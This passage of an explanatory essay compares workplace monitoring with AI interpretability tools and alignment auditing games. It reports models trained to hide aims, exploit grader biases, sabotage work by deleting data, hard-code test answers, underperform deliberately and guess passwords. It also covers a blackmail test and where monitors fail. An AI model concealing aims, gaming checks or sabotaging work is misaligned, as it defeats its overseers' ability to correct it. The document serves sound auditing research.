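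Fuel use gives some evidence that the recorders changed how people drove. Among long-haul trucks driven by company drivers, those with trip recorders travelled about 0.29 miles further per gallon, compared with only 0.13 miles further among trucks driven by their owners. Owners already had a reason to drive carefully, so one would expect a smaller gain. The comparison is rough because few owners had recorders.

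The recorders directly reduced only company drivers' ability to deny how they had driven. An owner with a recorder could still refuse a load. But once a firm could check how its employees drove, it had less reason to let drivers own the trucks, and a driver who didn't own the truck could not threaten to leave with it. Monitoring made company drivers a better substitute for owners, so the firm depended on owners less. Further evidence that bargaining mattered comes from the surveys, where on-board computers reduced driver ownership more for trailers that could pick up return loads than for logging, livestock and similar trailers, which usually come back empty.

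An organization may have given people control over something valuable because it could not check their work. If it can later check the work, it may take that control back. This is an important exception to the idea that watching people does not change how much an organization depends on them. Management had given no such control to the maintenance workers in the tobacco factories, so a camera over each machine would not have had the same effect.

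Company drivers also kept some power. Baker and Hubbard report that dispatchers had to talk drivers into unpleasant hauls, often by promising better ones later, especially when a driver was far from base and the firm had nobody else nearby, which a recorder doesn't change. The surveys tracked trucks, not drivers, and did not record what drivers obtained by bargaining, so they show that fewer drivers held the stronger position but not how much any particular driver lost.

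The largest gains in efficiency came from more advanced computers, which also sent dispatchers the truck's location and let them exchange messages with the driver. Hubbard's *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* found that in 1997 trucks with these devices covered 13% more miles with a load on board, for the same time in use, than trucks without on-board computers. Simple trip recorders raised the figure by only about 2%. Hubbard attributes the difference to better dispatching and finds little evidence that stronger incentives for drivers contributed. A dispatcher who knows where every truck is can find another one when a driver refuses, so this information may reduce dependence on any one driver more than a perfect record of driving would.

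The two kinds of information even had opposite effects on the industry. Baker and Hubbard (2002) report in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* that features for checking drivers led companies with goods to ship to use more of their own trucks, while features for allocating trucks led them to hire more outside carriers.

### Mechanics who follow the rules

A machine can record truck driving fairly well, but maintenance is harder to capture. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, studied it using Crozier and Friedberg's method. The fieldwork in 1992 and 1993 focused on planned shutdowns, when crews have to refuel the reactor and complete hundreds of tests and repairs on a tight schedule. American plants required workers to follow written procedures to the letter, although everyone knew the procedures were incomplete.

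Crozier's theory predicts that mechanics will exploit gaps in the procedures. Bourrier had already seen this at a French nuclear plant, where managers acknowledged the workers' skill only by quietly leaving such gaps. The workers showed their competence and kept some autonomy and power by filling them. At the two American plants, which Bourrier calls A1 and A2, workers followed the procedures. Bourrier presents this as a result the theory failed to predict.

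A1 tried to remove uncertainty in advance. It prepared each shutdown for eighteen months and froze the plan four months before work began. Almost a hundred people worked in its planning centre. If a procedure did not work, neither the crew nor its foreman could change it. They had to go to an engineer, but A1 had as many of these engineers as foremen, and the engineers worked in the foremen's offices during a shutdown. Outside inspectors checked the repairs and gave advice when a crew got stuck.

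A2 had 37 planners but no detailed long-term plan for the shutdown. When a procedure failed, the foreman rewrote it with the crew. A committee of senior managers reviewed the changes every morning and had to approve any that affected safety equipment before the work went ahead. The inspectors were plant technicians who volunteered for a week at a time and reported to the head of quality control during that week. They told Bourrier that colleagues could not hide bad work from them.

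Inspection reduced deniability at both plants, but who depended on whom changed differently at each. A1 had in effect written the manual, and paid a large staff to keep it up to date. The plant relied less on what any one mechanic privately knew, and the crews came to rely on engineers and planners. A2 still needed its crews' judgement, and gave them official authority to use it as long as they put each change in writing. The crews could no longer alter a procedure in secret, but they kept a say in how to do the work, which their managers openly accepted.

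Workers also had reasons to accept this openness. Workers at A1 got help quickly, and their union did not want them to make decisions outside their jobs. Workers at A2 could get a bad procedure changed quickly. The committee there aimed for fast approval partly because crews who expected a delay might work around the rule, as workers at the French plant had done. This suggests that people are less likely to hide what they know when disclosing it solves a problem for them. Two plants under a strict safety regulator are not enough to establish a general rule, and Bourrier did not measure how much either group could gain by bargaining.

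Some power in these plants did not depend on secrecy. The supervisors who ran the reactor had to authorize any work on its equipment and could refuse if they thought the plant was not in a suitable condition. Maintenance crews resented this at every plant Bourrier studied. A perfect record of a supervisor's reasons might have exposed an unfair refusal, but the crews would still have needed the supervisor's authorization.

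### When workers cannot read the software

In all these cases, the superior is trying to learn about the subordinate, but delivery platforms also withhold information from their couriers. An app can track a courier's location and every order they accept or decline, while the courier may not know how the software uses this information to distribute work. *Black Box Power* (Heiland, 2022) uses Crozier and Friedberg's theory to argue that this opacity contributes decisively to management's control. The platform has its own zone of uncertainty, because couriers cannot predict how it will distribute work.

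A courier who is offered a low fee to carry a heavy order up a steep hill may want to decline but accept anyway, suspecting that the software will send fewer offers later if they refuse. The platform has then obtained a concession without making a threat, and perhaps without having any rule that penalises refusals. Heiland describes couriers who monitor their own behaviour carefully and obey in anticipation. Because they are tracked, they can hardly claim to have been somewhere else. Opacity makes them more cautious still, since they don't know what counts against them and have to be careful about everything.

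Heiland also criticizes accounts that assume the software's control is complete, and argues that couriers keep limited room to act. The platform still needs someone to carry the food, but how much a courier can gain from this depends mainly on whether another courier is available. A record of the first courier's movements does not change that. Information about the software could help the courier more. If couriers learned that declining an order had no effect on later offers, they could refuse the steep hill without worrying about losing future work, even though the platform would still see every refusal.

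## How much of a model's internal state can be read?

A model's activations have no units or names, so overseers need a further tool to translate them, whereas a trucking firm can directly use the speed in miles per hour that a trip recorder logs. Some tools answer one yes-or-no question about what a model was computing. Others produce a list of features, a few paragraphs of prose or a ranking of words. Prose is the easiest of these to read, but readers can't tell from the text alone whether a sentence is true.

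Most tools start from the list of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next at one word fragment. Researchers call the whole list an "activation", so a model with a hundred layers produces a hundred activations per fragment. A tool usually reads only one of them, and someone has to choose which.

### Probes and dictionaries

A probe, the simplest kind of detector, multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the probe's weights were 2 and −1. The activation (3, 1) would score 5 and (0, 2) would score −2, so a probe with a threshold of zero would flag only (3, 1). Researchers find the weights by collecting activations from texts they have labelled as having or lacking some property, then adjusting the weights until the scores separate the two groups.

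A trained probe takes very little compute to run, but the labels needed to train it can be hard to get. To detect when a model found a fault but left it out of its report, an overseer needs examples of models doing that and examples of models honestly missing a fault, which look the same from the outside. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that methods trained on labelled examples share this limit, because researchers can supply labels only where they have some way of learning the truth.

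A probe may also pick up information in the activation that the model doesn't use, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For example, a probe might correctly detect that a program contains a bug even though that information had no effect on what the model reported.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation *h* as a weighted sum of a few of them:

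*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each direction *d* is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activation accurately while keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero. Researchers hope that a direction needed in only a few situations will represent a single concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The directions are unlabeled, so a person or another model has to read the texts in which a direction is strongest and work out what they have in common.

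The dictionary may lack an entry for the thing an overseer wants to know about, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe these gaps as unpredictable. Researchers can estimate how much is missing overall by replacing the original activation with the rebuilt one and measuring how well the model then predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in a series of short posts titled *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted at a single layer, the model usually predicted text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

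Bushnaq thought that many people had missed this because papers reported the rise in the model's prediction error, and the damage that a rise represents depends on the starting error. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model makes its easy improvements early in training and needs far more computation for each later one. An autoencoder that caught only half of a model's features, or only a tenth, might therefore raise the error by a small fraction of a unit. Bushnaq's figures are rough extrapolations about the autoencoders of 2024, but the same problem affects any tool that researchers grade by the rise in error.

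### Turning an activation into prose

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) represents an activation in ordinary sentences instead of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 word fragments. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from this explanation. It isn't given the activation or the text that the model under study was processing, so any information specific to that activation has to come from the explanation.

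Training tries to minimize the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt activation *ĥ*, averaged over many activations:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The loss alone is hard to interpret, so the researchers compare it with the loss from a lazy strategy, which is to guess the mean activation *h̄* every time. This gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

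FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

An FVE of 0 means the explanations are no more useful than the mean, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. For example, if guessing the mean gave an average squared error of 0.50 and the NLA gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

If the verbalizer and reconstructor start as plain copies of the model, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never encountered an activation in place of a word. To avoid this, the researchers cut off passages of text at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This warm start brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

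The two modules then trained together without example descriptions. Training reinforced the verbalizer's explanations that let the reconstructor come closest to the original, while the reconstructor learned to use the explanations better. The finished NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much training.

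### Why accurate reconstruction can come with false explanations

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could score well with gibberish if they shared a private code. Something like this happened in some early runs without the warm start, which degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

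The pair could also score well if the verbalizer repeated the text the model had been reading, since the reconstructor could process that text much as the original model did. The explanation would then be accurate but add nothing to what the overseer already had. The NLAs do sometimes quote their input, but they can't quote all of it, because the researchers trained them on texts longer than an explanation is allowed to be.

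The researchers worry most that the verbalizer, a full language model, might draw its own conclusions. Given an activation that contains only "a repair task" and "failure", it might add that the model was hiding something, because stories about failed repairs often involve concealment. A probe is much less able to invent such details because it only multiplies and adds. The warm start may have made the problem worse by teaching the verbalizer another model's guesses about what language models attend to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start introduced unknown biases.

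The researchers have some evidence that the explanations nevertheless describe something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's explanation at the line break, before the model had started the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times, and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. With this change, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time, although some of the results were odd.

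The same explanation also falsely quoted lines of verse that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Such false statements, called confabulations, raise doubts about everything else the NLA produces. An overseer can check a quotation against the prompt, but has no such check for a statement that the model is planning a rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the confabulations they could check. They ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identify each claim it made about the text and judge whether the claim was right. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details such as names and quotations. For example, the NLA claimed that a passage about Korean historical records referred to a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The passage didn't mention that chronicle, but the claim was on the right subject, and most of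 the false claims were similarly close.

The researchers also ran the NLA separately on each of the last ten word fragments of a text, and found that claims that appeared at several of them were more likely to be true than claims that appeared at only one. Checking for repetition helps filter out random inventions, but it may not catch a consistent bias, because the same verbalizer produces all ten explanations.

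A claim that matches nothing in the activation shouldn't help the reconstructor rebuild it. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction did suffer more from the loss of true claims than false ones, but the results were too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, while the FVE climbed.

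Suppose an NLA is applied to the failed software repair, and its explanations repeatedly mention that the model has located a fault in the code that handles dates. Given the evidence about themes and details, "located a fault" deserves more trust than "handles dates". But the overseer can check the date code, and finding a fault there would be good evidence for the whole explanation. If the date code has no fault, the overseer is left with a plausible theme and no way to test it. The measured error rates don't settle whether the theme is correct, because they cover only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

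What an NLA reveals can also depend on which layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced explanations that mentioned those errors. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the odd habits that resulted, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the grading errors, so an overseer who used only that layer would have missed the cause of the habits.

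Reading every layer would avoid having to choose among them, but it would take a great deal of computation. At about 500 tokens of explanation per activation, explaining a thousand-token reply would take half a million tokens for one layer and fifty million for a hundred layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider an NLA impractical for reading every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, even at a single layer. Overseers therefore have to choose which layers and tokens to read before they know what those contain.

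### The words a model is disposed to produce

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Its output is less expressive than an NLA's but leaves less room for made-up content. For each entry in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later.

The calculation rests on small nudges. If someone slightly raises one number in an activation, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the model's final activation, from which the model computes the probability of each word. The Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities, with an entry for the effect of each number in the earlier activation on each number in the final one. A table from a single prompt would mix up what an activation generally does with how the model happens to use it in that prompt. The researchers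 therefore averaged over a thousand prompts, and over the current and all later positions in each text:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t′*) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), with *t′* at or after *t*.

Multiplying *J* by the table the model uses to turn final activations into word scores gives one vector for each word. In a much simplified example, suppose raising the first number in an activation by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.2 in one prompt and by 0.4 in another. The sensitivities are 2 and 4, so the average is 3. If the average for the second number is −1, the vector for "spider" is (3, −1). An activation of (2, 1) then gives "spider" a score of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. The actual lens also rescales the result. It scores every word in the vocabulary this way and ranks them.

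The top words often appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy out a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange". In another example, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in code it was reading, which is close to what the overseer of the failed repair wants to know.

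In most places in a text, only about 25 of these vectors are active at above-chance levels. Several vectors may combine to represent one idea, so 25 active vectors do not necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the lens at any one time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activation that a small set of these vectors can account for, and find that it never makes up more than 10% of the activation's variance.

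The researchers tested whether the model uses what the lens shows by swapping one concept for another. In one test, they prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activation with an equal amount of "ant" and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 factual questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

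The model can use the same vector to answer different questions. After the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in reply to three questions about France. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Number swaps worked especially poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form the lens doesn't match.

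A further experiment showed that, for this kind of reasoning, most of the effect on the answer comes through the J-space, a small part of the activation. The researchers identified each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split its representation into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The part inside accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the part outside changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space fixed.

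### Practised behaviour

Other tasks bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of these tasks, though it affected only some of them.

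Sometimes the relevant information doesn't appear in the lens. The model can continue a text that has fixed-width lines and break each line at about the right column, which requires some count of the characters. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model did this. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the reply. The model had access to the count in both cases, but an observer with only the lens would have missed it while the model was breaking lines.

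When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space vectors at each position, the model still answered multiple-choice questions and judged the sentiment of a text about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. In a plain-language account of the work, Anthropic says the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. The researchers also admit they cannot predict whether a given task will use it.

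They concede that this limits the lens as a safety tool. If the model can carry out a routine computation without the J-space, it may be able to do the same with misaligned behaviour it has practised enough. Training can repeat a behaviour many times, so a model often rated well for giving up early on hard repairs might come to do so as automatically as it breaks a line of text. Words like "stop" or "pretend" might then never show up in the lens. A probe might still catch the habit, but only if somebody suspected it and could collect labelled examples.

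The lens has other gaps. It covers only concepts with a single entry in the vocabulary, so it shows "prompt injection" (hidden instructions planted in a text that a model reads) as two separate words. Its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the model's layers, either because those layers contain nothing to put into words or because the method fails there. It also doesn't show how concepts are related. If "bug" and "hide" both appeared during the failed repair, the overseer couldn't tell whether the model was hiding a bug or had concluded that a previous programmer had hidden one.

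### Reading single neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries, verbalizers and lenses partly because the network's own units seemed unreadable. In 2023 the evidence for this was strong. In one small model, human raters couldn't form any hypothesis about what the median neuron did, and a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports both results in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* but argues against the conclusion people drew from them.

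The essay gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Many neurons that seem to combine unrelated things developed from a single starting point. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

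Counting a neuron's jobs involves judgement. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Whether that is one job or several depends on how weak a response the observer counts and how broadly they define a job. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises treating any single score for "cleanliness" as a rough guide.

Anthropic published related work in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Earlier researchers mostly studied which texts make a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap studied what the neuron then contributes to the model's output. They found one neuron that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The two are unrelated, but the neuron contributes the word "John" in both cases, so its effect is easy to describe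 even though its triggers are not. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This had been one reason to think that single neurons were the wrong place to look for how models store facts. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so someone who reads them all can see what they have in common.

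In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide measurements to accompany Cammarata's essay. In another model from the Qwen family, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in the part of the network they studied. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is an easy comparison. For example, the description "the *Titanic*" would pass even if the neuron responded to every kind of steamship, because random text seldom mentions steamships.

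*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the finding that most activations can be dropped. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to hold the rise in its prediction error to 2.9% or less. Larger models need a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each word fragment rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger models have so many more neurons. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure, so its results concern how much there is to read, not whether each neuron is readable.

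It is also uncertain how far any of this extends to the most capable models. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), a commentator who admires the work, writes that outsiders have no idea whether the techniques apply to models with private designs, though it is fair to expect that some will.

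Together, the autumn's papers make a good case that networks are easier to read than researchers believed in 2023. If that holds, overseers may be able to do more of their reading directly on the model, without a second network that might confabulate. But readable neurons are not always the best tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

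### What the percentages measure

These figures are percentages of different things, so they can't be added together, and none of them is the share of a model that researchers now understand. An NLA's score is a share of the variation in lists of numbers, and Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles. The 70% success rate for swapped concepts is a share of trials on questions that the researchers chose because they already knew the intermediate step.

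How much a part of an activation varies is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the topic of the text, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on whether the model has found the fault in the software. If each number is equally likely to take either value, the variances are 100 and 1. A tool that reads the first number perfectly and misses the second has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 100/101, or about 99%, but the overseer still doesn't learn whether the model has found the fault, which is the useful information.

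Something similar can happen in a real model. The J-space contains under a tenth of the variance but has most of the effect on multi-step reasoning. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, which is enough to include the entire J-space. NLAs evidently capture some of the J-space, since the explanation of the couplet mentioned a rabbit, but FVE doesn't measure how much of it they miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller models but still did best on four of their five tests of how informative the explanations were. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives little reason to treat FVE as a measure of understanding.

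Percentages of neurons raise a different problem, because a small percentage can still be thousands of neurons. The biggest model in the Qwen3 family that inneratom-ai reports on needs about 187,000 neurons for each word fragment. If Cammarata's 2% to 4% applied to them, nobody would understand about 3,700 to 7,500 of the neurons used for each fragment. The percentage doesn't show whether those neurons do anything important or only trivial bookkeeping.

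Even a complete set of neuron descriptions would not by itself explain a particular output, just as a drawing of a cigarette machine doesn't show which part has failed. An overseer who knew what every neuron does would still have to work out how thousands of them combined, over a thousand fragments of text, to produce a report that the fault could not be found.

A more useful percentage would be how often a tool correctly answers one specific question, such as whether a model has left something out of its report. The result would apply only to that question, and perhaps only to models like those tested. To measure this, researchers would need cases where they already knew the answer. They can check a claim about the text a model was reading by looking at the text, but to check a claim about what the model is withholding, they may first have to give the model a secret to keep.

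## Do auditors with inside access find hidden aims?

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to pursue an aim and conceal it, then ask people or AI agents who don't know the aim to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can score the investigators, which nobody can do in an audit of an ordinary model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) presents the games as a way to address whether auditors caught everything, a question every real audit leaves open.

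### A model that exploits its graders

Marks and colleagues set up a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) that other researchers have since reused. Their target is the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that adds chocolate to recipes. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, supposedly share. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

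Anyone who chats with this model for long enough may notice one of its odd habits, but to win, an auditor has to find the reason behind them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden aim. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in the early versions of this game depended crucially on access to the training data, so the teams' result does not show that reading activations would have been enough.

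People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could start each run without knowing the answer. It won 13% of its runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. At a 13% success rate, five independent attempts have about a 50% chance of including a correct answer, but someone still has to recognize which answer is correct.

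Agents in those experiments could win with the help of a sparse autoencoder only when its training data included the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been mostly an indirect way of searching those documents.

### The game with natural language autoencoders

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original. The agent could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. The researchers trained both interpretability tools on generic text only. Each run ended with a written report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded. To win, the agent had to establish that the target knew about its graders' biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study. Listing the target's odd habits was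 not enough.

Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that agents with neither won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases".

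This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal an aim that a model conceals, but auditors might do worse on an unfamiliar model. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to read. The NLA also started as a copy of the target, as it would in a real audit. It therefore inherited whatever the target had learned from the invented documents, and some of its explanations may reflect its own knowledge of the study. The NLA mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

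Even with these advantages, agents without the training data failed in at least 85% of runs. Detecting at most 15% of refusals would remove only a little of a repairer's deniability. In the earlier bargaining example, a guaranteed fine of 1,000 francs for refusing to help lowered the repairer's price from 1,250 francs to 750. If the workshop head caught only 15% of refusals, the expected fine would be 150 francs and the price would fall only to 1,175.

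### What the training records revealed

Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the invented ones, won more often than agents that could search all the training data. An NLA gave them no further advantage. These agents searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with the full data seemed to assume that the trouble came from later training, and mostly searched there.

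Auditors therefore learned more from the right part of this model's training records than from its activations. But these records were unusually informative, because they included documents in which the researchers had spelled out the biases in plain English. Anthropic points out that, in practice, the data behind a hidden aim may be extremely rare, or no particular data may be responsible.

Training records have also helped explain behaviour that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, and in one transcript they referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. Based on these explanations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the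 original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

Reviewers sometimes find a problem in training records before they test for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that staff reviewing training episodes noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. They then built a test in which a model faced a login screen without having the password. Every production Claude model they tested tried to guess the login details in every trial.

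### Fifty-six models with something to hide

The result of a game with one target model may depend on that model's peculiarities. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another invents citations about AI safety. The researchers taught each version its behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained it not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

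An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The three best tools used prompts and did not read activations. One gave the model plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the model write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third supplied the opening words of the model's reply (51.6%). In each case, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these techniques worked no better than chat.

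Tools that read or altered activations helped most with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, agents did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool, meant to make a model more honest by adding a direction to its activations, cut overall success to 22.3%. With this tool, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents followed these false leads.

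Part of the difficulty was that the agent didn't always understand what the tools showed it. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. The agent did better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where the autoencoder's features led it to ask about AI policy. On one version of that model, it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 using chat alone. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

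None of the activation-based tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. But when the agent had this model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs on each of two versions of the model.

These results count against the idea that inside access is generally the best way to find hidden behaviour, but they are not conclusive, because AuditBench did not include NLAs and Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak investigator by late 2026 standards. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without inside access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. This deliberate underperformance is the closest case to a model that stops looking for a software fault and reports that it cannot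 find one.

### Telling saboteurs from innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, and the agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses. In a real audit, the model may have no hidden aim, and the auditor may wrongly accuse it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two versions without that training. An automated agent probed all five, and Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge them from the results.

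Bowman classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was guilty and less than 50% confidence that each innocent model was. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts usually flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

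The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and one saboteur mentioned its "hidden goal" in its written reasoning. The test therefore gives some assurance against careless saboteurs but little against careful ones. Even so, Bowman missed some evidence. One of the models, given the words "The next time I'm deployed," continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic.

### Recognizing a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In one run, the model chose not to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario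 designed to manipulate me".

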